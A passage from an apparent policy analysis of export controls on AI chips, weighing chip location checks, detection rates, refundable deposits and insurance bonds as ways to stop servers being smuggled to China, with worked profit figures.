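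An owner could also disconnect a chip so that it stopped responding. A missing reply would not prove diversion, but BIS would know which data centre to inspect. Some missing replies would be false alarms, because honest owners also take chips offline for repairs or security. Whether to require a feature or reward it depends partly on how mature the technology is. A requirement makes sense for timing signals, which existing chips can already support. A reward is safer for features that still need years of research, because companies can drop a design that doesn't work and lose only the reward.

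If location checks exposed 40 percent of diverted chips, they would exceed one third, the highest detection rate the deterrence calculation requires, and smuggling would lose money whatever the chips sold for in China. But the calculation also requires someone to seize the server and collect the fine, which a location signal from Shenzhen cannot do. BIS could still refuse new chips to the data centre that lost the old ones, which would matter to a large company but hardly at all to one set up for a single deal.

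### Deposits and bonds

A refundable deposit would deal with the problem of collecting fines by taking the money first. Neither the two bills nor the rebuilding.tech proposal includes one. As an illustration, a foreign data centre could pay a deposit when it bought a server and get it back after, say, four years if the chips could still confirm their location or an inspector had seen them.

In the $300,000 example, a smuggler makes $150,000 on each server. If the checks always worked, a deposit slightly above $150,000 would remove that profit without a court case or the help of a foreign government. If they exposed only 60 percent of diverted servers, the deposit would have to exceed $250,000. At the October 2026 price of an H200 server, the profit is $600,000, so the deposit would have to be twice the purchase price even if the checks always worked. Deposits could therefore discourage smuggling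 when premiums are moderate, but they would be impractical at the premiums of late 2026.

Honest buyers would object to having their money tied up. For a company that borrows at 8 percent a year, a $150,000 deposit costs $12,000 a year, or 16 percent of the server's price over four years, unless the government pays interest. A bond would be cheaper. An insurer would promise to pay the $150,000 if the chips disappeared, and would charge a premium of perhaps $3,000 a year if it trusted the buyer. The insurer would also have a financial reason to investigate the buyer, though it would lack access to secret intelligence and would care about the chips' whereabouts only insofar as it might lose $150,000.

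A court might have to decide whether a deposit that most buyers get back is a licence fee under ECRA. Even if the deposit were lawful, a state-funded laboratory could forfeit the money and keep the server. The deposit would then work like an ordinary export charge.
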